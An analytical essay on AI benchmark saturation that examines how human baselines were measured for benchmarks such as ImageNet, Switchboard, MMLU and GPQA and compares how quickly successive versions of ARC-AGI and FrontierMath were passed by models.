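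Models could still improve on the benchmark when it came out in June 2026. Its 25 programs vary widely in size, and every model failed on the most complex ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the makers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, mostly on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. The public leaderboard now uses only the medium and large programs. Models may owe some of their success to memory, because they have probably seen the original code in training. But they also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they had memorised.

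Some AI safety researchers expect benchmark makers to fall behind the models. Harder tasks cost more to write and check, and much of that work needs scarce experts. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take a specialist 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. That could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. It would also take so long that models might solve the tasks before the benchmark is published. These researchers expect that by about mid-2027, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to show that a leading model lacks a dangerous ability.

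Esposito and Zhang similarly model the cost of a useful question as rising ever more steeply as the frontier advances. They assume this on the grounds that top experts are scarce, and don't measure how the cost of new questions has changed.

Adamczewski and his colleague Greg Burnham accept that costs are rising but are much more optimistic. Adamczewski argued on the podcast that knowing what AI can do also becomes more valuable as AI gets more powerful, so people should be willing to pay more for it. Burnham suggested comparing benchmark budgets with AI companies' revenue. He also noted that models had saturated whole groups of benchmarks before, around GPT-4 and again when reasoning models arrived, and that people had made harder ones each time. He thinks it used to be too easy to make a benchmark on which models initially scored zero.

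They suggested ways to deal with the lead time. Several people can write tasks at once, and Adamczewski thought work on MirrorCode would have gone much faster with three engineers instead of one. He guessed that AI tools had doubled his own speed, though he was very unsure. Halving the lead time in the faster of the two examples above would double the benchmark's life after release, from three months to six. Burnham recommended publishing a few hard tasks early and abandoning the project if models solve them.

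These answers apply better to some parts of the job than to others. Burnham said the bottleneck for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, was finding suitable problems, which AI wasn't very good at. And Adamczewski's estimate comes from a software project, where AI tools are especially useful.

The two sides disagree partly because they want benchmarks for different purposes. To show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer needs a test that the model still fails at every new release. Burnham mainly wants to learn what AI systems can do, and he learns something even from a benchmark that models solve completely on its first day. He could be right that there will always be more tasks to test, even if the pessimists are right that the tests needed for safety decisions will arrive too late.

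Benchmark makers can also raise the difficulty only so far without changing the kind of test. In May 2026 Epoch AI declared that the old design for reasoning benchmarks was obsolete. That design used text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within several hours. Epoch AI suggested giving up at least one of these features. For example, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions each part first appears in. The best models scored about 40%, while people seemed to need well under half an hour for the task.

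Another suggestion was to set tasks that no human has managed, such as open mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check. This lets makers aim much further ahead of current models, but their benchmarks will have no human baseline, so even the ones that last a long time can't appear on a chart of time to human level.

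## How much depends on what counts as human level?

A benchmark can appear on a saturation chart only if someone decides which score counts as human level. On the charted benchmarks, that score may come from one person who practised for the test, a vote among crowdworkers, or an estimate of what an expert would get.

### Who the humans were

| Benchmark | Who represents humans | Human score |
|---|---|---|
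| ImageNet | one trained annotator, on 1,500 images | 5.1% error |
| Switchboard | professional transcribers, in two rival measurements | 5.9% or 5.1% error |
| SQuAD 1.1 | single crowdworkers | 82.3 exact match, 91.2 F1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | majority vote of about five crowdworkers | 89.5 F1 |
| GLUE | majority vote of five crowdworkers, on up to 500 examples per task | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE | mostly votes among crowdworkers, often on 100 examples per task | 89.8 |
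| MMLU | nobody (an estimate of expert performance) | 89.8% |
| HumanEval | apparently nobody | no measured score |

No one seems to have published a test of people on HumanEval, so a chart that shows AI passing humans on it has to use an assumed human score.

The usual figure for human error on ImageNet comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), in which a single annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 others. An answer counted as wrong only if all five guesses were wrong. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%.

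Both annotators labeled the same 204 images. The first got 11 wrong and the second 24, but they both got the same image wrong in only 5 cases. An "optimistic" human, who gets an image right whenever either annotator did, would therefore have an error rate of about 2.4%. GoogLeNet, a leading model of 2014, got 10 of these images wrong (4.9%). It was about as accurate as the first annotator and much more accurate than the second, but it made twice as many mistakes as the optimistic human.

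The two versions of SQuAD also measure human performance differently, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023; NLU is natural language understanding). For SQuAD 1.1, the benchmark's creators treated one crowdworker's answer as the human prediction and compared it with other workers' answers. For SQuAD 2.0, they used the majority vote of a small group of workers, which removes many individual mistakes.

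On GLUE, the crowdworkers who set the human baseline had much less preparation than the models. Nangia and Bowman gave each of them 20 practice examples per task. One task asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and BERT had trained on 364,000 examples of it. BERT beat the crowdworkers on this task by more than 12 points on F1, but scored below them when trained on only 1,000 examples. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels, so some of BERT's lead probably came from learning how its makers labelled unclear cases.

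They called their baseline conservative, and one of GLUE's nine tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, shows how much that matters. In an earlier study, linguistics PhD students had scored 4.9 points higher on this task than the baseline's crowdworkers did. Because the nine tasks count equally, using the linguists' score would raise the human average by about 0.5 points, from 87.1 to 87.6. MT-DNN also scored 87.6 when it "passed" humans in June 2019, so it would only have tied with them.

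SuperGLUE's human score is also less precise than it looks. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, and got 89% right, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. BoolQ makes up an eighth of the overall score, so it alone adds about 0.4 points of uncertainty to the human average, more than the 0.1 points by which the first model passed that average.

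### Switchboard's two human error rates

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) measured how well professional transcribers do in their ordinary work. Microsoft, where the researchers worked, already sent recordings to a transcription company every week. One week, the researchers added the Switchboard test recordings without comment. One transcriber typed up each recording and a second corrected the text. The corrected transcripts had an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 5.8% for Microsoft's system.

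Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM doubted that people made this many errors, because the field had long cited a human error rate of 4%, a number Xiong and colleagues had traced to a "personal communication". For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), the IBM team had three transcribers with good track records work independently, and a fourth person checked the results. The transcribers knew the official transcription rules and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio. Their final error rates were 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6%, and the team took the best one as human performance. By this standard, neither Microsoft's system nor IBM's own, which had an error rate of 5.5%, had reached human level.

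Microsoft reached 5.1% in August 2017, as Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. The choice between the two measurements therefore moves the date by ten months. This hardly matters for a benchmark that lasted so long. The starting date matters more, since October 2016 is 24 years after the release of the Switchboard recordings in 1992, but only 16 years after the evaluation in 2000 that supplied the test set. (Ruder's "more than 15 years" would fit the later start.)

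If human level is the old 4% figure, AI would have reached it later than August 2017, since Microsoft's 5.1% was more than a point above that. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, reported a record of 5.0% for systems trained on only 300 hours of Switchboard recordings. They set another record with a larger training set, and thought that result practically reached the limit of the benchmark.

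The disagreement was much larger for CallHome, the other half of the same evaluation, which consists of calls between friends and family. Microsoft measured a human error rate of 11.3% and IBM 6.8%. In October 2016 Microsoft's system scored 11.0%, slightly better than humans by Microsoft's measurement but much worse by IBM's. IBM's own system still had an error rate of 10.3% in March 2017, and Saon and colleagues called human parity on CallHome "a distant dream". The choice of transcribers would have mattered much more if the chart makers had picked CallHome instead of Switchboard.

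Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, suggest a reason for this difference. IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation, while Microsoft's got the same short segments as the machine. Microsoft's test compared people and machines under more equal conditions, and IBM's came closer to measuring what people can do. Stolcke and Droppo point out that people could do better still if more of them worked on each recording or discussed their disagreements, so someone has to decide how much human effort is enough.

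### MMLU lasted no time at all, or more than three years

MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) gives two human scores for it. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. Experts would score an estimated 89.8%.

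Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the second number without having anyone take the test. Where exam statistics were available, they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exams. For the other subjects they made "an educated guess". The estimate therefore describes performance near the top in all 57 subjects, which a panel of specialists might manage but probably no single person could.

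Two models had already passed the crowdworkers when MMLU came out in September 2020. In the same paper, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, scored 48.9%. The time to human level was therefore zero. On the saturation charts, the scaling rule would even place the starting point above the human line:

$$\frac{48.9 - 34.5}{|48.9 - 34.5|} = +1$$

No model passed the expert estimate until December 2023, when Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0%. By this standard, models took three years and three months to reach human level on MMLU. The date depends on the method, because Google had the model generate 32 answers to each question. With the usual prompt of five worked examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, so a chart that counted only scores from that prompt would show a later date.

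Both dates are correct, but they use different human baselines. The first is when a model outscored people recruited online, and the second is when a model matched a hypothetical panel of top exam candidates. A chart that labels either baseline "human performance" hides the fact that using the other would move the date by more than three years.

MATH has a similar spread. Its human baseline is a medallist's score of 90%, but a computer science PhD student got 40%. Using the student's score instead would have given MATH a much shorter lifetime.

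### GPQA and the choice of finishing line

People disagree about how long GPQA took to saturate. Some AI safety researchers consider it to have been saturated about a year after early 2024. Greg Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that it lasted two years, until the winter of 2025.

They seem to mean different finishing lines. On GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report, there are two scores for experts. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 81.2% from the original GPQA study and 69.7% from PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI. Using the developers' announced scores gives these times from the benchmark's release in November 2023:

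| Finishing line | First model past it | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| 69.7% (OpenAI's experts) | OpenAI's o1, September 2024, 78% | 10 months |
| 80%, and 81.2% (original experts) | OpenAI's o3, December 2024, 88% | 13 months |
| 90% (near the ceiling) | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025, 92% | 24 months |

The first view fits the 80% line and Burnham's fits the 90% line. (OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024 but didn't release the model until the following April, so even the 80% line has two defensible dates.)

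The choice of what counts as human level can reverse the trend. Models took 13 to 17 months to reach GLUE's human baseline. On GPQA, they took less time than that to match OpenAI's experts, but more time to reach 90%. Comparing the time to reach human level on an old benchmark with the time to reach a near-ceiling score on a new one therefore tends to hide a speed-up, while the reverse comparison tends to show one that didn't happen.

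The expert scores may be a little too high or too low for reasons unrelated to expertise. People who had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields scored only 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. This is a sign of selection, because questions that non-experts happened to get wrong were more likely to enter the subset. If questions that the original experts got right were also more likely to enter, that would help explain why those experts scored over 11 points higher than the ones OpenAI recruited later.

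### From crowdworkers to experts

Since about 2016, human baselines for well-known text benchmarks have shifted from crowdworkers towards experts. SQuAD, GLUE, SuperGLUE and HellaSwag all used crowdworkers. MMLU used an estimate of expert performance, GPQA used people with doctoral training, and FrontierMath used teams drawn from 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts. With four and a half hours and internet access, those teams together solved 35% of the problems they were given.

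The main reason is that the questions became harder. Crowdworkers on GPQA would mostly guess, and a baseline near chance would be useless.

This shift makes recent benchmarks last longer by the chart's measure, so it would hide a speed-up. The effect could be large. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that on technical and scientific benchmarks, models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. Changing the baseline from average humans to experts would add more than two years to a benchmark's lifetime. The estimate is rough because most of the human groups had only two to four scores.

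The original 2021 chart probably has the opposite bias, however. Among its older benchmarks, professional transcribers set the human standard for Switchboard, and an annotator who had practised on 500 images set it for ImageNet. For the newer ones, SQuAD and GLUE, crowdworkers with little or no practice set it. So the human standard was easier to beat on the newer benchmarks, which also have the shorter lines on the chart.

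The choice of humans probably doesn't explain most of the difference between the old and new lines. Replacing IBM's careful transcribers with Microsoft's ordinary ones shortens Switchboard's lifetime by only ten months, while the old benchmarks lasted between 6 and 24 years. The choice matters much more among the newer benchmarks, where lifetimes differ by months.

### Can the human scores support the comparison?

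Declerck and colleagues argue that researchers have claimed "superhuman" performance on language tasks without adequate grounds. They examined SQuAD and SuperGLUE. The best systems had outscored people on 6 of the 10 SuperGLUE tasks.

On almost all of those tasks, people answered only a small part of the test set, while systems answered all of it. The method of combining people's answers also varied by task. For a task about word meanings, the creators averaged individual scores, and for most others they took a vote. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a reading task, to $23.75 on the six tasks that SuperGLUE's creators measured themselves.

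Systems beat people on the reading tasks ReCoRD and MultiRC, among others. On MultiRC, the best system in the comparison led by 7.8 points, but people made errors on 18.2% of simple true-or-false decisions. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low or undisclosed pay contributed to these results, though nobody tested this by paying another group more. They also found answer keys that looked wrong. In one example, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked incorrect.

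These faults mostly make people look worse than they are, which would make the crossings appear earlier than they were. Better human tests might only have delayed the crossings rather than prevented them, because by 2023 the best systems led people in exact matches by 8.3 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0. Declerck and colleagues accept that the evidence doesn't show that people are better either.

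In 2025, Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about human baselines in AI evaluations generally. According to a summary by General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support strong comparisons between people and AI. Wei and colleagues proposed a checklist for future studies.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks with questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

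They then tested how much such details matter by having 153 people answer questions drawn from 960 image-question pairs. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and could look as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Thirteen of 20 models beat people in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

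Few benchmark makers would give people only 80 milliseconds to view an image, so this range is wider than we would expect in practice. But even with unlimited viewing time, showing people the question before the image raised their score by 5.2 points. That is more than enough to change the date when models pass the human score on a benchmark where the leading models have similar scores.

The study also shows that a careful protocol doesn't always produce the best human score. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues measured at most 60.6%, even though they offered only two answers per question. Participants couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see.

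### Keep the human baseline or replace it?

Human baselines are worth keeping partly because they make scores easier to interpret. Most readers can't interpret a capability of 2.54 on a statistical scale, as General-Purpose AI Policy Lab points out, but they can understand "about as good as a domain expert on these questions". Testing people also helps find faulty questions. If careful people do badly on a simple task, the answer key may be wrong, and Declerck and colleagues looked for errors mainly in tasks with suspiciously low human scores.

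Better reporting could fix part of the problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks which resources people could use and how their test differed from the AI's. If there is no human baseline, it asks developers to explain why.

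Researchers can instead call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models, as Akhtar and colleagues do with their index. This definition requires no human participants, so it works for the many benchmarks that lack a human score. It's also a better guide to whether a benchmark is still useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), for example, reported that the best model on a visual question-answering test scored 84.3%, against about 80% for people, which left room for better models to score higher.

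If saturation means that the best models can't be separated statistically, growing competition could make it seem to speed up. The best models can tie because they have all reached the ceiling, but also because more companies are building equally good models. A model from a company that leads the field by a year stands out on almost every benchmark, but if five companies are level, their models will tie sooner, even if the best score rises no faster than before.

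Comparisons of benchmark lifetimes would be better if they used several fixed thresholds for every benchmark, such as the score of untrained people, the score of experts and 90%. Researchers could then check, for each threshold separately, whether models reach it sooner on newer benchmarks. This would cost more for old benchmarks, because someone would have to recruit experts to take tests that are no longer of interest.

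Researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved when an AI system working alone beats a human baseline. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that this convention encourages developers to replace people, and that evaluations should instead measure how much people achieve with AI. The paper cites evidence that making an AI more accurate on its own can make a human–AI team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

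The obvious objection is that testing every new model with human partners would be expensive. Kulveit and colleagues would keep cheap solo tests for basic screening, use simulated partners for quick experiments, and save tests with real people mainly for systems close to deployment. Their proposal would give some benchmarks a use after AI alone has passed the human score, because a person and an AI together might still do better than either alone. It wouldn't provide a new score at which to call a benchmark saturated.

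### Passing the baseline without having the skill

A model can match even a perfectly measured human baseline without having the skill that the benchmark's name suggests. On ImageNet, part of a model's score comes from predicting the dataset's labels, including incorrect ones. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked the validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that a third of the images called for more than one label.

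When they scored models against the corrected labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for models trained specifically to classify images, but by 5–6% for general models that handle both text and images. A likely explanation is that the specialised models had learned patterns peculiar to ImageNet's original labels, which gave them an advantage when they were scored against those labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected more reliable labels for *Are we done with ImageNet?* and similarly found that recent models had improved substantially less than their scores on the original labels suggested.

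When researchers built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure, models did worse on it, while people did about equally well on both sets, according to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the models' drop to the new set having more images with several valid labels, so the drop is not clear evidence that the models lacked the human skill. A model could name something that was really in one of those images and still be marked wrong.

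Stronger evidence comes from language inference, a GLUE task that involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT came close to human accuracy on the ordinary test data. Declerck and colleagues report that other researchers traced much of this success to cues in wording and sentence structure that usually pointed to the right answer. On examples built so that these cues pointed to the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy fell to chance or below.

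Such shortcuts may have sped up progress to human level more on the newer language benchmarks in the 2021 chart than on the older benchmarks. Crowdworkers wrote many of the sentences in language-inference datasets, and they often relied on simple habits, such as adding a negative word to create a contradiction. The digits in MNIST and the telephone calls in Switchboard came from people who weren't inventing test questions, so those datasets couldn't contain this particular shortcut.

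## Do later versions of a benchmark fall faster than earlier ones?

The saturation charts compare benchmarks with different tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits and solving pronoun puzzles, and different human baselines, such as trained transcribers and crowdworkers. Comparing successive versions of one benchmark avoids some of these differences, because the same people usually make them, with the same aim and a similar format.

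Results are mixed for the older language benchmarks. Models took less time to reach the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1, but SuperGLUE outlasted GLUE, and HellaSwag seems to have outlasted SWAG by years. In two newer families, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, later versions have mostly fallen faster.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Since every task has its own rule, memorising answers doesn't help.

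Progress was slow for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score was only about 34% by early 2024, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. That year's competition raised the record to 55.5%. Then, on 20 December, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

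ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but the grids are generally larger and a task often combines several rules. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for language models without a reasoning step and single-digit scores for reasoning models. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% that May, which Chollet and colleagues considered too low to mean much. By December, ARC Prize had measured 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Results*, ARC Prize's dated list of scores, gives 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

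The third version is a collection of small, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. When ARC Prize released the games on 25 March 2026, its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put frontier AI at 0.26%. The highest launch score in its paper about the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, GPT-6 reached 99.95% in early September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

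Those last two scores come from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month.

### FrontierMath and its fourth tier

Epoch AI released FrontierMath on 7 November 2024, with 300 unpublished problems in three tiers. The easiest are about as hard as olympiad problems, and the hardest resemble research questions from the start of a doctorate. Leading models solved less than 2% of the problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

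Tier 4 followed on 11 July 2025. Its 50 problems came mostly from professors and postdocs, who spent weeks on a small piece of research and then turned the result into a question with an answer that a computer can check. The best model started at about 5%. (Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on a prediction market, gives 6.25%, which would be 3 of the 48 private problems.)

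GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro, which was out by March 2026, set records of 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected version of all four tiers, and Digital Applied (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on Tiers 1–3.

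In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 problems that remained private. The model also solved the only problem that no AI had solved before. henry reports that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that at least one AI model had solved each problem.

### The same thresholds for every version

ARC Prize's human scores are a poor basis for comparing its versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize lists humans at 100%, but only because at least two people solved each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, notes that in the set used to rank models, 9 or 10 people tried a typical task and about 4.8 of them solved it, so an average participant scored 53% or less. The Decoder gives 60% for average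 test-takers.

If 53% is human level, models reached it on ARC-AGI-2 within ten months. If 100% is, they still hadn't reached it after almost twenty.

Fixed thresholds avoid this. The table uses 50% and 85%, the second of which was also ARC Prize's threshold for its grand prize.

| Version | Released | Early score | Time to 50% | Time to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020) | about 5 years | about 5 years |
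| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | 8–10 months | at most 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | March 2026 | at most 0.5% (no adapter) | 5 months | 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | at most 0.5% | 5 months | not reached by GPT-6.2 Astra |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | under 2% | about 16 months | at most 19 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 5–6% | 8–11 months | at most 11 months |

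"At most" marks cases where a model may have passed the threshold somewhat earlier. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, Google's Gemini Deep Think had already scored about 85%.

In the table, benchmarks fall faster and faster. Successive versions of ARC-AGI took five years, little more than one year, and then five months to fall. Much of this speedup can be explained without assuming that progress keeps accelerating.

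### Two versions, one leap

Fable 5 scored above 85% on all four FrontierMath tiers in June 2026. The eight-month difference between the two lifetimes in the table comes entirely from their release dates. As with MNIST and ImageNet, a single advance could explain why both lifetimes ended.

Errors in the benchmark may also explain the date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. If a correct solution to a faulty problem always counted as wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 57% on the old Tiers 1–3 and 62% on the old Tier 4. It may have been impossible to pass 85% on either until the corrected version came out.

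We can correct for this roughly by making the same extreme assumption. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% on Tiers 1–3 then corresponds to 87% of the sound problems, and its score of 38% on Tier 4 corresponds to 61%. Tiers 1–3 would then have lasted about 16 months, and Tier 4 would still have lasted less time, between 8 and 11 months. This isn't a strong result, because Tier 4 has only 50 problems and the assumption is generous.

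ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, but reasoning models weren't available for most of that time. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the o3 preview scored above 85% three months later. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without a reasoning step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This suggests that the high scores came from reasoning rather than from steady growth in model size.

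Measured from the arrival of reasoning models, ARC-AGI-1 lasted three months and ARC-AGI-2 up to fifteen. This comparison is flawed in one way, since ARC-AGI-2 didn't exist yet when o1 came out, but it shows that the drop from five years to fifteen months is little evidence of a continuing trend, because the single leap to reasoning models is enough to explain it.

### When makers release a successor, and for which benchmarks

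Benchmark makers tend to release a successor when models are beating the current version. ARC-AGI-2, for example, came out three months after o3's result. The first version is in use during the slow years before a burst of progress, while the successor starts during or just after the burst. If fast progress lasts for a while, the successor will saturate sooner than the first version did, even if progress later returns to its old pace.

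Fame adds to this effect, because ARC-AGI-1, like the old benchmarks on the charts, became well known partly for taking so long to saturate. If luck accounts for some of that time, one would expect its successors to saturate sooner.

ARC-AGI-1's fame also led more people to try to solve it. The 2020 competition offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. By 2024 the prize pool was over a million dollars and 1,430 teams took part. ARC Prize now routinely tests new models from the big AI companies. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 had this attention from their first day, unlike ARC-AGI-1.

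Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, whether on purpose or not. Its evidence is a piece of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours and gave the grids only as numbers, but the model wrote about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but it doesn't show how much the data raised its score.

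FrontierMath raises a similar worry because OpenAI funded it and has access to many of the problems and solutions. But the results for GPT-5.4 Pro don't suggest much of an advantage. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch AI had held back. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant.

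### Aiming at the weaknesses of current models

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, describes each new version as a response to limitations that progress on the previous one had revealed. The versions therefore differ in more than difficulty.

Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, long before reasoning models appeared. The entries to the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible rules, and the new tasks were meant to resist this kind of search. Reasoning models later beat ARC-AGI-2, so Chollet and colleagues had spent part of their effort blocking a different method from the one that succeeded.

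ARC-AGI-3 was a more direct response to reasoning models. Its makers chose abilities that the static puzzles had never tested, such as exploring an unfamiliar place and working out the goal. Models can score very low when a new kind of test launches, partly because nobody has yet prepared them for that kind of task. Scores may rise quickly once developers start preparing them.

ARC-AGI-3's makers kept the private games different from the 25 public ones so that practice on the public games would help less. This makes the fast rise in scores more impressive, but models may still have benefited from training on other games.

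### The same model on a different setup

The test setup has changed more on ARC-AGI-3 than on any other version. At launch, ARC Prize planned to report official scores without a harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. It chose this because of an experiment in which researchers wrote harnesses for a few public games and then tried them on others. With such a harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

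OpenAI objected to the way ARC Prize tested its models. ARC Prize had measured 7.8% for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI said that with its latest programming interface and two extra settings, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that general settings available to every user are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark is off limits.

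ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score. On the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much this matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
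| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The rise from under 1% to 99.9% thus reflects both better models and a better setup. The launch scores should be compared with the standard scores, not the adapted ones, because the models tested at launch didn't have the adapter either. One can still defend the adapted scores as a measure of what AI systems can do, since people don't lose their train of thought between moves.

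The scoring rule also makes the launch scores look worse than a simple count of finished levels would. For each completed level, the score is

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

where "human actions" is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. (With an even number of people, it is the higher of the two middle values.) A model that needs twice as many actions as this gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, after which ARC Prize stops the run. Later levels count for more, so a model that completes only the first of five levels can get at most a fifteenth of the points for that game.

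GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to win. ARC Prize describes the pattern as nearly binary: once a leading model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person. Scores would then rise steeply with capability, which may partly explain why ARC-AGI-3 lasted such a short time.

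ARC-AGI-1's date also depends on whether unreleased models count. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at medium effort, far below the preview version's score, and in May 2025 the best score in Chollet and colleagues' list was 56%. Counting only released models would add at least five months to ARC-AGI-1's lifetime and make the drop in lifetime from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 look larger.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that from November 2025, models taking FrontierMath were allowed ten times as many tokens (units of text that models read and write), because more and more of them were running out. Tiers 1–3 were a year old by then and Tier 4 only four months, so Tier 4 spent much less time under the old limit. This also shortens the later version's lifetime relative to the earlier one's.

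### From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3

The step from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence for a speed-up in these families. Both came out after the first reasoning models, so the jump in performance that ended ARC-AGI-1 can't explain the difference. Neither had been around long enough to become famous for lasting. The time for a model to reach 50% fell from 8–10 months to 5, and this holds for both the standard and adapted setups because GPT-6 Astra passed 50% on each.

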